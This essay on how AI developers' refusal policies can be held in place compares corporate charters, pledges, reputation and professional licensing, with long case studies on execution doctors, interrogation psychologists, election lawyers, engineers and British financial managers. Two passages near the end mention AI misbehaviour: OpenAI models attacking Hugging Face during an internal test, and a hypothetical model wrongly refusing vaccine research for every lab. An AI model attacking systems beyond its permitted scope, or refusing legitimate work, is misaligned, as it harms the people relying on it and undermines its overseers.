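The 2026 letters achieved less. As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. By February 27, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that night. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over it the following week. More than thirty employees of the two companies then signed a court brief supporting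 Anthropic, which helped a competitor but imposed no direct penalty on their employers. In April, more than 600 Google employees reportedly asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google still made an agreement with the Pentagon.

The small share of employees who signed may explain part of the difference. Google's parent company had about 190,000 employees by then, so 600 signatures represented about a third of 1 percent. That understates the pressure if many signers worked in the AI laboratory, where each departure would hurt more. But managers had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The money at stake had grown, and rivals had shown that they would take the work. Employees who sign a letter can threaten a company, rather than just try to persuade its managers, when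 enough of them would really leave. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, and the board gave way within days.

Individual resignations can still embarrass a company. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives," though the resignation did not stop its share offering. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. So the policy was still useful to Anthropic's reputation seven months after the company dropped its promise to pause. Fortune (2026) described both Anthropic and OpenAI at the time as struggling to balance safety against developing better models while they prepared to sell shares.

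### Anthropic's share offering

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The center also accuses Anthropic of weakening its scaling policy in February. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they also include people who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

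Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest IPO ever, and that the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day.

The offering is weak evidence that investors don't care about a developer's reputation for safety, or that they care a great deal and trusted Anthropic more than its critics. The statement appeared too late to affect most investors' decisions, and much of its content about the scaling policy had been public for nine months. Anthropic also didn't drop a refusal policy that week, so investors had no reversal to punish.

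Even a fairly large effect would have been hard to detect. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, a fall of roughly $260 billion in a few hours. If the statement had reduced the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation by 1 percent, the $15 billion loss would have been much smaller than the day's other movements.

Better evidence would come from a developer that unexpectedly dropped a well-known restriction while its shares were trading. Google did this in February 2025, but it published its new principles on the same day as its quarterly results, and the results moved its share price for other reasons.

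### Climate targets that vanished

Companies outside AI have been making public promises for much longer, and researchers have been able to tally the outcomes. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions of a given type.

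By the companies' own reports, 633 of them (about 61 percent) met their targets and 88 (9 percent) missed them. The remaining 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on the target without ever saying they had met it. Finnair, for instance, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

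Some of the companies that went silent had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But where the researchers could calculate the result from disclosed emissions, 63 percent would have missed their targets. Only 15 percent of these targets disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain the silence.

The media covered three of the 88 missed targets and none of the targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices or trading volume when news of a missed target came out. Companies that missed their targets also didn't suffer significantly worse media sentiment, lower overall environmental ratings or more shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets, and those that missed them mostly kept that benefit.

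The companies had admitted all three failures that reached the news in their own reports. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6 percent and FedEx's about 4 percent relative to what the researchers expected, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two share price drops are weak evidence, but the researchers worry that the public may punish honest companies more than those that say nothing. Something similar may be true of AI developers. Anthropic explained its retreat from the pause pledge at length and received long, detailed criticism, while xAI gave up its public benefit status and escaped notice for more than a year.

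Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental reporting or put a price on carbon. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it openly, although they can't rule out other explanations.

Reputation should protect refusal policies better than it protects climate targets. Journalists follow the leading AI companies closely, and one spotted OpenAI's deletion of its military ban within two days. Breaking a refusal policy can also produce a victim or a scandal, which missing an emissions target rarely does. But these advantages apply mostly to a few famous companies and to rules in public documents. An exception in a confidential contract could go unnoticed for as long as Finnair's target did, or longer.

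### When reputation works against a restriction

A developer can also lose favor by keeping a restriction. Employees who own stock have a direct interest in sales, and Anthropic's offering made that interest very large. The 80 percent of their stock that the seven founders have pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The 20 percent they would keep comes to

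112 ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 = $28 billion,

or about $4 billion each. The pledge makes them less likely to drop a policy for personal gain. It does not make them indifferent to the share price, because a 10 percent fall would also take about $11 billion from the causes they want to support. A founder could sincerely argue that a profitable exception to the company's rules would save lives through charity.

Many customers want fewer refusals. Caswell says ChatGPT users who complain that every request seems to come with a disclaimer have a legitimate reason to try another product. Someone annoyed by a warning on a medical question is not asking for help with mass surveillance. But complaints and cancellations are easier to measure than quiet approval, so managers may hear much more from people who ran into a refusal than from people who were glad of one.

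Government officials can make a restriction costly by attaching a political label to it. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost its Pentagon contract. The label may have attracted some of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend. But a defense contractor would have reason to avoid Anthropic, since buying from it could put the contractor's own government work at risk. A developer that sells mainly to such contractors may therefore have a reason to drop its refusal policy if it becomes known for refusing.

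## How licensing binds individual professionals and how well it has held

Customers, employees and investors can punish a developer by leaving it, but they can't stop a particular manager or engineer from working in the field again. In medicine and law, a state can bar someone from practicing by revoking their occupational license.

### From complaint to lost livelihood

Licensing starts with a law that makes it an offense to do certain work, such as treating patients or representing clients in court, without a license. A board then writes rules of conduct or adopts those of a professional association. Most boards consist mainly of members of the profession. North Carolina law, for example, reserves seats on the medical board for a physician assistant and a nurse practitioner, and the state's General Assembly appoints two members of the public.

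New York's law lets "any person" report a professional for misconduct. The board decides whether to investigate, and can then reprimand or fine the professional, or suspend or revoke the license. In California, according to the State Bar's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred*, a prosecutor's office within the bar investigates lawyers and brings charges, a special court hears them, and the state supreme court imposes the penalty. The prosecutors need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil lawsuits.

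### Why a license strengthens a refusal

An employer can pay an employee's fine, but it can't give back a license. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital tells a doctor earning $300,000 a year to do something her board forbids. If she refuses, the hospital will fire her and she will spend six months finding another job, which costs her $150,000. If she agrees and the board finds out, she will lose her license and earn $80,000 a year in other work for the remaining 20 years of her career, a loss of $4.4 million. Let q be the chance that this happens. On money alone, she does better to refuse if

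q × 4,400,000 > 150,000,

which means any q above about 3.4 percent. At 10 percent, her expected loss from agreeing is $440,000, so the hospital would have to offer her about $290,000 on top of her salary to change her mind. If the board could only fine her $50,000, the hospital could simply promise to pay the fine.

A doctor's license also makes her refusal easier to believe. Schelling's house buyer had to arrange a bet that made paying a higher price ruinous for him, but the doctor can simply tell her employer that agreeing could end her career. The hospital can't buy off the licensing board, and any licensed doctor it hires in her place is subject to the same rule, so it may gain nothing by firing her.

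All of this depends on q, and serious discipline is rare. Public Citizen's ranking of state medical boards for 2017 to 2019 found between about 0.3 and 2.3 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, depending on the state. At one per 1,000, a doctor with an average risk would have about a 4 percent chance of serious discipline over a 40-year career:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04.

American Bar Association figures show about 2,900 cases of public discipline against lawyers in 2018, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of the profession, even counting reprimands.

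Most members of a profession never break a serious rule, so these rates don't measure how likely a rule-breaker is to lose a license. A low rate could mean that boards are lenient or that the threat of losing a license deters violations. Cases in which an employer or a government wanted a professional to break a rule are more informative.

### Doctors at executions

States that execute prisoners by lethal injection often want a doctor there to find a vein, monitor the prisoner or pronounce death. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organization in the US, has opposed this since 1980. Its *Capital Punishment* (2022) is specific enough to leave little room for reinterpretation. It forbids doctors to prescribe or prepare the drugs, start the intravenous lines, monitor vital signs, give technical advice or attend as a physician. A doctor may certify the death once someone else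 has declared it, and may give a prisoner a tranquilizer for anxiety beforehand if he asks for it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) can't enforce its ethics code against doctors who take part in executions. *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (Alper, 2009) explains that the association can only expel members, and about 80 percent of American doctors didn't belong to it. Only a state board can revoke a license, and only seven death-penalty states mentioned the AMA's code in their own rules for doctors.

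In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the principle by announcing that it might discipline doctors who helped with an execution. The board allowed doctors to attend, since state law required one to be present, but it warned against "any verbal or physical activity" that facilitated the execution (American Medical News, 2007). In March the state's corrections department sued, saying it could no longer find doctors willing to take part.

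This is the best evidence that a threat to a license can change what professionals do. The board had not disciplined anyone, yet a state with thousands of doctors reportedly couldn't hire one. The department had a reason to exaggerate, since it wanted a court to overturn the policy. Prisoners were also challenging lethal injection in court at the time. But *NC executions could resume* (Orendain, 2009) also reports that the policy effectively forced a moratorium on executions.

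On May 1, 2009, the state supreme court ruled 4–3 for the corrections department. The board had thought a doctor could be present without helping, but the majority thought the law envisioned some professional role. The Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* quotes the court's finding that the policy "directly contravenes the specific requirement of physician presence." The legislature had created both the board and the death penalty law, and the court wrote that letting the board punish participants would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly." American Medical News (2009) reported that the decision overturned the country's only medical board policy that made breaking the AMA's rule on executions punishable. Other lawsuits kept executions from resuming soon afterward.

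Courts in California and Georgia had already reached similar results. In 1998, a California appeals court reasoned that because the legislature had provided for doctors at executions, it could not have meant to let a medical board punish them for taking part. Georgia's medical board refused to act on a complaint, and the courts upheld its refusal. Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged* reports that Georgia's corrections department then sought a law to stop future challenges to participants' licenses.

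Several states have passed laws that protect doctors who take part in executions from discipline by licensing boards. Illinois was among the first, after a 1994 complaint about doctors willing to take part in the execution of the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. By 2009, at least eight states had declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine. Ohio was one of only two death-penalty states whose statutes incorporated the AMA's code, but in 2014 its House passed a bill to protect execution doctors from the licensing board, according to The Marshall Project's *Ohio's New Frontier in Secrecy* (2014).

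The Idaho Legislature's *Practice of medicine and possession of controlled substances*, a statute last amended in 2026, combines several of these protections. It exempts executions from the laws on medical practice and keeps the names of the medical team secret, even in proceedings before a court or a board, so a complainant would have trouble learning whom to complain about. It also forbids the board to discipline the doctor, even if the name becomes known. In the Death Penalty Information Center's *An Anesthesiologist's Reflections on an Execution*, Joel Zivot, an anesthesiologist who watched an execution in Georgia, objects that under secrecy laws "medical boards are usurped."

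O'Reilly (2010) reported in *Doctors who aid in executions unlikely to face sanctions* that, as of February 2010, no American medical board had disciplined a doctor for taking part in an execution, although doctors had taken part in hundreds of them. In the hospital example, the license gave the doctor a financial reason to refuse only if her chance of losing it was above 3.4 percent, and for doctors who took part in executions that chance was close to zero.

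### One willing doctor

Some doctors refused to take part in executions even without a realistic threat to their licenses. In February 2006, two anesthesiologists withdrew hours before a California execution, and the state had to postpone it. The 1998 ruling had made discipline unlikely, so their own ethics or their colleagues' opinion probably mattered more than the risk of discipline.

But a state needs only one doctor, and a state with 10,000 has ten to choose from even if only one in a thousand is willing. When more careful people refuse, an employer may hire someone worse. In Missouri, Alan Doerhoff oversaw more than 50 executions, according to the ABA Journal's *Laws Shield Executioners*. Two hospitals had revoked his privileges. A federal judge eventually barred him from lethal injections after he admitted that he sometimes gave prisoners less sedative than the state's guidelines required,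 which he blamed on dyslexia.

Defenders of doctors' participation in executions make a similar point. The anesthesiologist David Waisel argues that it is cruel to permit executions but keep away the people who could carry them out humanely. Many states used a sedative, then a drug that paralyzes the prisoner, then one that stops the heart, so a prisoner who got too little sedative could be in agony without being able to show it. Alper, who worked at a law school's death penalty clinic, thinks medical boards should probably not discipline doctors who take part to relieve suffering.

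Those motives can lead a doctor further than he intended. One doctor told the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande that he had agreed only to monitor prisoners' hearts, but because he was there, he was soon inserting intravenous lines and helping whenever something went wrong. The AMA's broad rule would have kept him out from the start.

Whether professionals' refusals do any good depends largely on whether they prevent the act or just leave it to less competent people. In North Carolina, the medical board's threat to discipline doctors who took part in executions reportedly stopped executions for a time. Missouri found a doctor willing to take part, Alan Doerhoff, whose competence had been questioned.

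### Psychologists and interrogations

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, psychologists advised American interrogators at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. The military requires its psychologists to hold a state license, according to a complaint from the Center for Justice and Accountability, a human rights group. State boards therefore did not need the Pentagon's permission to stop a military psychologist from practicing.

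The rules themselves were weak, partly because the employer had influenced them. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) investigated the American Psychological Association (APA) at its own request. Their report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, found that APA officials had secretly worked with Defense Department officials to keep the association's 2005 interrogation guidelines from being stricter than the department's own. The department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave the field many millions of dollars in grants and contracts.

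The 2005 guidelines prohibited torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but APA officials knew that the government defined torture very narrowly. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from using techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a big loophole. The final version replaced that passage with wording handwritten by a Defense Department official, which contained no such ban.

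In 2002, the APA had already revised its general ethics code to let psychologists follow a law or an order that conflicted with the code if they couldn't resolve the conflict. Hoffman's team found that the APA had proposed this change before the attacks, mainly to protect psychologists who faced subpoenas or military orders for patients' records. But it meant that a psychologist who wanted to refuse an order could no longer say that the code required refusal.

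The APA also did little about complaints. It kept one against Major John Leso, an Army psychologist at Guantanamo, open for six years as a "preliminary investigation" and then closed it. After a complaint against James Mitchell, who helped design the CIA's interrogation program, the staff found three members with that name but never checked whether any was the right one. Mitchell resigned nine months later with the complaint still pending. Five people whom the review criticized later sued for defamation, and the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page lists a task force among the society's responses.

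Like the AMA, the APA could at most expel a member, so complainants also went to licensing boards in five states. None of the boards brought formal charges, according to *Beyond the APA*, a Just Security article by a lawyer who worked with the complainants. In Ohio, they submitted a 50-page complaint, with more than 1,000 pages of documents, against Larry James, a retired Army psychologist who had served at Guantanamo. Months later, the board replied in three sentences that it was unable to take formal action. The Texas board found insufficient evidence against Mitchell, although the APA had told it that the alleged conduct violated APA ethics, the National Law Journal reported.

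The lawyer accuses the boards of stonewalling. Some of the allegations may have been hard to prove because much of the evidence was secret. But when a board gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the board was unwilling to confront the military.

In declining to investigate, the head of New York's disciplinary office wrote that Leso's alleged conduct was not the practice of psychology, because he had no therapist-patient relationship with the detainees. Steven Reisner, the psychologist who had complained, sued and lost. In *Matter of Reisner v Catone* (2011), Judge Saliann Scarpulla held that a person's right to complain does not include a right to an investigation. She also held that Reisner lacked standing because he had not suffered an injury different from the general public's. Judges in Ohio, Texas and Louisiana dismissed similar suits on standing too,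 leaving complainants unable to force a board to act.

The New York office had already revoked or suspended the licenses of at least four psychologists that year, as the Center for Justice and Accountability noted during the case. But it declined to apply its rules to a psychologist using his skills on people who were not his patients. Idaho's law similarly places execution doctors outside the rules. *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, an article on the conflict between state law and medical ethics, argues instead that medical ethics bind doctors whenever they use medical knowledge and skills. Whether the rules cover work on people who are not clients matters a great deal for refusals, because those are often the people who need protecting.

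### Lawyers after the 2020 election

Several lawyers who helped Donald Trump try to overturn the 2020 presidential election lost their licenses. A New York court suspended Rudy Giuliani in June 2021 and disbarred him in 2024, and the District of Columbia followed. New York disbarred Kenneth Chesebro in 2025. On April 15, 2026, California's supreme court disbarred John Eastman, a former law school dean, as California Courts' *California officially disbars John Eastman* (2026) reports.

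The State Bar Court had found Eastman culpable on 10 of 11 charges, including misleading courts and public officials with false claims about the election. The California Supreme Court disbarred him without a recorded dissent, according to At the Lectern's *California Supreme Court disbars President Trump's lawyer, John Eastman* (2026). More than five years had passed since the conduct, but his license had been inactive for two of them. A judge's recommendation of disbarment makes a license inactive three days after the lawyer receives the order, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Court Hearing Judge Recommends John Eastman's Disbarment*. Trump had pardoned Eastman before the disbarment, as NTD's *Attorney Pardoned by Trump Disbarred in California* (2026) notes, but a presidential pardon covers only federal crimes and can't restore a state license.

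Discipline was easier here than in the other two professions. The lawyers had made many of their claims in public or in court filings, so nobody had to uncover them. No law authorized the lawyers to lie, whereas the states had expressly provided for doctors at executions. The false claims had also targeted the courts, which control lawyers' discipline. Even so, Sidney Powell, another lawyer who had promoted claims of fraud, kept her Texas license after judges dismissed the bar's case against her, partly because of defects in its evidence.

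It is harder to show that licensing helped any lawyer refuse. Some law firms withdrew from the Trump campaign's lawsuits in November 2020, but they were also under heavy public criticism. The rules prohibited dishonesty but not work for the campaign, so a lawyer could pursue the same goal with honest arguments.

The case of Jeffrey Clark tests whether a license can restrain someone who works for the federal government. As a senior Justice Department official in 2020, he drafted a letter suggesting possible election fraud in Georgia and urged his superiors to send it, but they refused. In July 2025 a disciplinary board in the District of Columbia recommended disbarring him for attempted dishonesty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jeffrey Clark Faces Disbarment Over 2020 Election* (2025). By then Clark was in charge of regulatory review at the White House budget office (E&E News, *Trump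 regulatory czar Jeffrey Clark should be disbarred*), so his employer had given him an important job while he fought to keep a license it could not protect.

On May 13, 2026, the Justice Department sued to stop the proceedings. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Sues DC Over Discipline of Trump Ally for Election Role* (2026) quotes the department's argument that such discipline "chills" government lawyers from giving candid advice. The argument has some merit, because a lawyer who fears disbarment over an unsent draft may keep quiet about an unpopular but legitimate idea. But the same fear is supposed to discourage dishonest advice. Attorneys general in 20 states objected that the suit would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local discipline, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*.

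The Washington Examiner's *Jeff Clark's yearslong disbarment fight tests reach of DC Bar* reports that Clark's defense had cost millions of dollars by the summer of 2026, and the local appeals court had not yet decided whether to disbar him. In November a federal judge rejected an attempt by Ed Martin, another former Justice Department official, to move an unrelated disciplinary case out of the local system, according to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026). If the Justice Department wins in Clark's case, its lawyers could gain a protection similar to the one Idaho gives execution doctors.

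Across the three professions, licensing seems to work best when the employer has no power over the licensing authority. A private hospital can't rewrite the medical board's rules, but a state that wants doctors to take part in executions can, because it created the board. The federal government has to persuade a board not to act or ask a court to stop it.

### Engineers and the industrial exemption

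Engineering is the licensed profession closest to AI development. A licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge or a public building and marks them with a personal seal, and officials generally won't accept them without it. The seal makes one named person responsible, so an investigator knows whom to question. The engineer can also refuse to approve an unsafe design simply by withholding the seal, and the employer would then need another engineer's.

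In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineering firm had approved a change that doubled the load on a critical connection. Missouri's board revoked the licenses of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The case shows that a board will punish engineers for carelessness after a disaster. It is weaker evidence of how well a seal protects an engineer who refuses an order, because nobody had ordered Gillum or Duncan to approve something they knew was dangerous.

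Most American engineers never use a seal. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers and other industrial companies from licensing, provided they don't offer their services directly to the public. By common estimates, only about a fifth of engineers hold a license. Companies argue that lawsuits and federal safety rules already hold them accountable for their products, and that one person can't sensibly vouch for a car or an aircraft that hundreds of people designed. But the exemption means that an engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous product has no license to cite, and the company can give the work to a colleague who doesn't risk losing a license by approving it.

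Massachusetts narrowed its exemption after a gas disaster. In September 2018, high pressure in Columbia Gas pipes caused fires and explosions in three towns in the state, killing one person. The work plan, which no licensed engineer had sealed, did not account for the sensors that controlled the pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board urged Massachusetts to end the exemption for gas work, and Massachusetts did so within months. Columbia Gas later pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid a $53 million fine, but its engineers remained free to work elsewhere.

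Software engineers have had little reason to get a license, because neither their employers nor the law required one. The national council that writes engineering exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

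## Licensing and corporate devices compared

The main advantage of a license over a corporate device is that a license holder can't amend her licensing board's rules, while a company can usually amend its own. The execution cases showed the limits of this advantage, since a legislature can overrule the board and an employer can look for someone else to do the work.

| Device | What it binds | Who enforces it | Who can undo it | Cost of the easiest exit | Who bears the cost |
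|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | Directors, to weigh a broad purpose | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Almost nothing, since the board can drop a refusal policy and keep the charter | Hardly anyone |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of most directors | The trustees | Probably the founders and employees together | Nothing if the trustees stay out of it; otherwise a fight over the board | Directors, who may lose their seats |
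| OpenAI Foundation | Directors, and decisions on safety and security | The Foundation and two attorneys general | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Possibly a court case against a state | The company |
| Public pledge | Whatever the company wrote | Public opinion, and prosecutors where a law applies | The company | Criticism after an open amendment | The company |
| Use restriction in a contract | The customer | The developer | The developer and the customer | Almost nothing if both want it gone | Neither |
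| Reputation | Whatever outsiders notice | Customers, staff and investors | Nobody directly, but people forget | Lost sales and staff, in amounts nobody can predict well | The company and its stockholders |
| Occupational license | One person's conduct in reserved work | A licensing board | The board, a court or a legislature | For the holder, a small chance of losing a career; for the employer, the trouble of replacing her | The license holder |

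Only the license puts the main penalty on the person who makes the decision. That penalty is large but, as the execution cases showed, unlikely to be imposed. Pledges have a different weakness. Outsiders soon noticed that OpenAI had deleted its military ban, but they had no power to penalize the company.

### One pair of hands and every copy of a model

If a doctor refuses to take part in an execution, the state can ask another doctor. A developer that trains a model to refuse a task makes every copy of that version refuse, but it can remove the refusal from all of them with one decision. Someone who wanted forbidden work from a thousand doctors would have to persuade each of them to risk their license.

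Mistakes spread the same way. In July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published *The Mills Review* on AI in retail finance. It warns that when many firms rely on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once. Likewise, a model that wrongly refused requests for help with vaccine research would refuse them from every laboratory using it.

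Licensing every engineer would therefore do little to protect a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 engineers at a developer know how to train a refusal away, and each has a 90 percent chance of declining to do it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them decline is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If the law required the approval of one licensed officer who was equally likely to decline, the refusal would have a 90 percent chance of surviving. If the company could dismiss her and try three successors, the chance would fall to

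0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

and in practice lower, because the company would pick successors it expected to agree.

Another problem is that the officer's career is worth fairly little compared with what the company could gain. Suppose she earns $2 million a year, has 15 years left to work, and could earn $500,000 a year without her license. Losing it would cost her $22.5 million. If she sees an even chance of that, her expected loss from approving a forbidden version is about $11 million. A company with a $200 million contract to gain could cover this with a bonus and still keep most of the money. A hospital would rarely have so much to gain from one doctor's cooperation. The officer may have other reasons to refuse, such as her conscience, her colleagues or the risk of prison.

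### What a license for AI work would need

The most detailed licensing proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a license. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would set technical and ethical standards, and engineers who broke them could lose their livelihood. Sharma expects this to help engineers resist their employers. For example, if the profession prohibited releasing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to release them.

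Such a law must first define the work it reserves for license holders. Sharma would let the board decide, and thinks training a model must count but compiling the data might not. She would leave out research laboratories and open-source communities because they don't build products for the public. That exclusion could miss a lot of the work at a leading developer. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. For refusals, a narrower definition would probably work better. The law could reserve only the approval of any version of a very large model that lacks a listed refusal, whether the version is for the public, a single customer or the company's own staff. Testers sometimes need such versions, so the officer could approve them under set conditions.

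The rule must also be specific enough for a board to judge whether an engineer broke it. Sharma's model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years revising. She wants courts to judge engineers by "customary care," meaning what competent colleagues do, and to tolerate minority opinions that have responsible support. This would protect honest engineers from juries that don't understand the work, but it would not protect a refusal policy very well, because an engineer who removed one would need only responsible support for her view. A flat prohibition, like the American Medical Association's list of things a doctor may not do at an execution, would protect the policy better.

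To judge a case, a board would need the power to demand training records, internal messages and customer contracts, some of them classified. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' testing and governance as highly opaque, with verification done largely by the companies and the evaluators they hire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that checks an AI agent's actions against its owner's policy before the agent acts, and that records each result. Those records would help a board find out whether a safeguard was running, but not why someone switched it off.

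Finally, the law has to name a person whose approval the company needs. Sharma adapts the engineer's seal for this purpose, so that whoever gives final approval to a product would answer for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Sharma prefers a federal board because AI crosses state lines, and that makes sense for private customers. But a rule against surveillance by federal agencies would then depend on a board that answers to the same government as those agencies. State boards would be harder for the Pentagon to influence, although Congress could override them.

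### What lawmakers and others have proposed

David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California, mentioned Sharma's idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to a Fordham blog. The idea does not appear to have become a bill. The surgeon Dana Suskind has called for a milder measure, an oath, in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (2025). An oath may influence the people who swear it, but without a board to enforce it, it is another public pledge.

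Most of the liability proposals of 2026 concern companies:

- Under a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, third parties would find it easier to take AI developers to court, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
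- Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

A criminal law aimed at "developers" might apply to individual executives, depending on its wording. Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues in a Fortune commentary that it should, at least when executives knowingly put the public at risk.

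The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. It kept the usual malpractice standards for doctors, lawyers and engineers, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A doctor who relied on a bad model would have remained personally liable even if the company that built it was protected.

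American officials have moved toward licensing AI models and the organizations that verify AI systems, but not engineers. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe this as de facto licensing. A House discussion draft from the same month would license outside verification organizations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).

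The idea of a certified responsible officer has had less attention. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came fairly close to it. The bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but not to hold a license.

### Named managers in British finance

Britain already has a system of this kind for finance. After the 2008 crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016. A firm must assign each important area of its business to a named senior manager, whom regulators must approve. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager unless she took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Firms may not pay these fines for their staff. Firms themselves certify each year that lower-ranking employees in risky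 jobs are fit to do them.

*The Mills Review* says the regime could keep firms from pursuing "growth at all costs" and treating fines as a "priced risk." In GRIP's *Why the City's enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency*, the lawyer Simon Morris says a board "nods off" when he talks about fines for companies but pays attention when directors themselves could face a fine or a ban.

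Regulators have seldom imposed either. The regime began with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, and by the end of 2019 covered roughly 48,000 more firms, according to the FCA. About 80,000 people are senior managers. The FCA later gave the outcomes of 30 investigations into senior managers that it had closed since January 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. None ended in a ban. It still had 23 senior managers under investigation, or

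23 ÷ 80,000 ≈ 0.03 percent

of the total. An earlier count in Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* investigation came to about 0.02 percent. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that 68 investigations since 2017 had led to just two final notices, the formal decisions that impose penalties.

The law firm Latham & Watkins says regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of penalties. But as with medical boards, a low number of penalties could mean either that managers behave well or that they have little to fear.

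The FCA appears to be paying more attention to individuals. GRIP reports that the FCA's 127 open operations in 2025/26 covered 218 individuals and 108 firms, though many of the individuals aren't senior managers. The FCA took action against eight individuals in the summer of 2026, but several of the cases followed criminal convictions or court findings. In one, the FCA banned a compliance officer six years after a court had disqualified him as a director.

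Unlike a fine, a ban can keep an executive out of senior roles, as two well-known cases show. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior roles over a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. According to the FCA, the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey used his majority shareholding to remove his firm's executive committee and put off his own disciplinary hearing. He had no such power over the FCA, and his lifetime ban survived a challenge in September 2026, as Prickett (2026) reports in *FCA warns firms to tighten non-financial misconduct compliance*. An AI founder who controlled his company's board would likewise be unable to remove an outside regulator.

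Neither man had refused an improper order or given in to one, so the cases provide little evidence about whether the regime helps managers refuse. A manager who quietly refused an order because she would be personally liable would leave hardly any public record.

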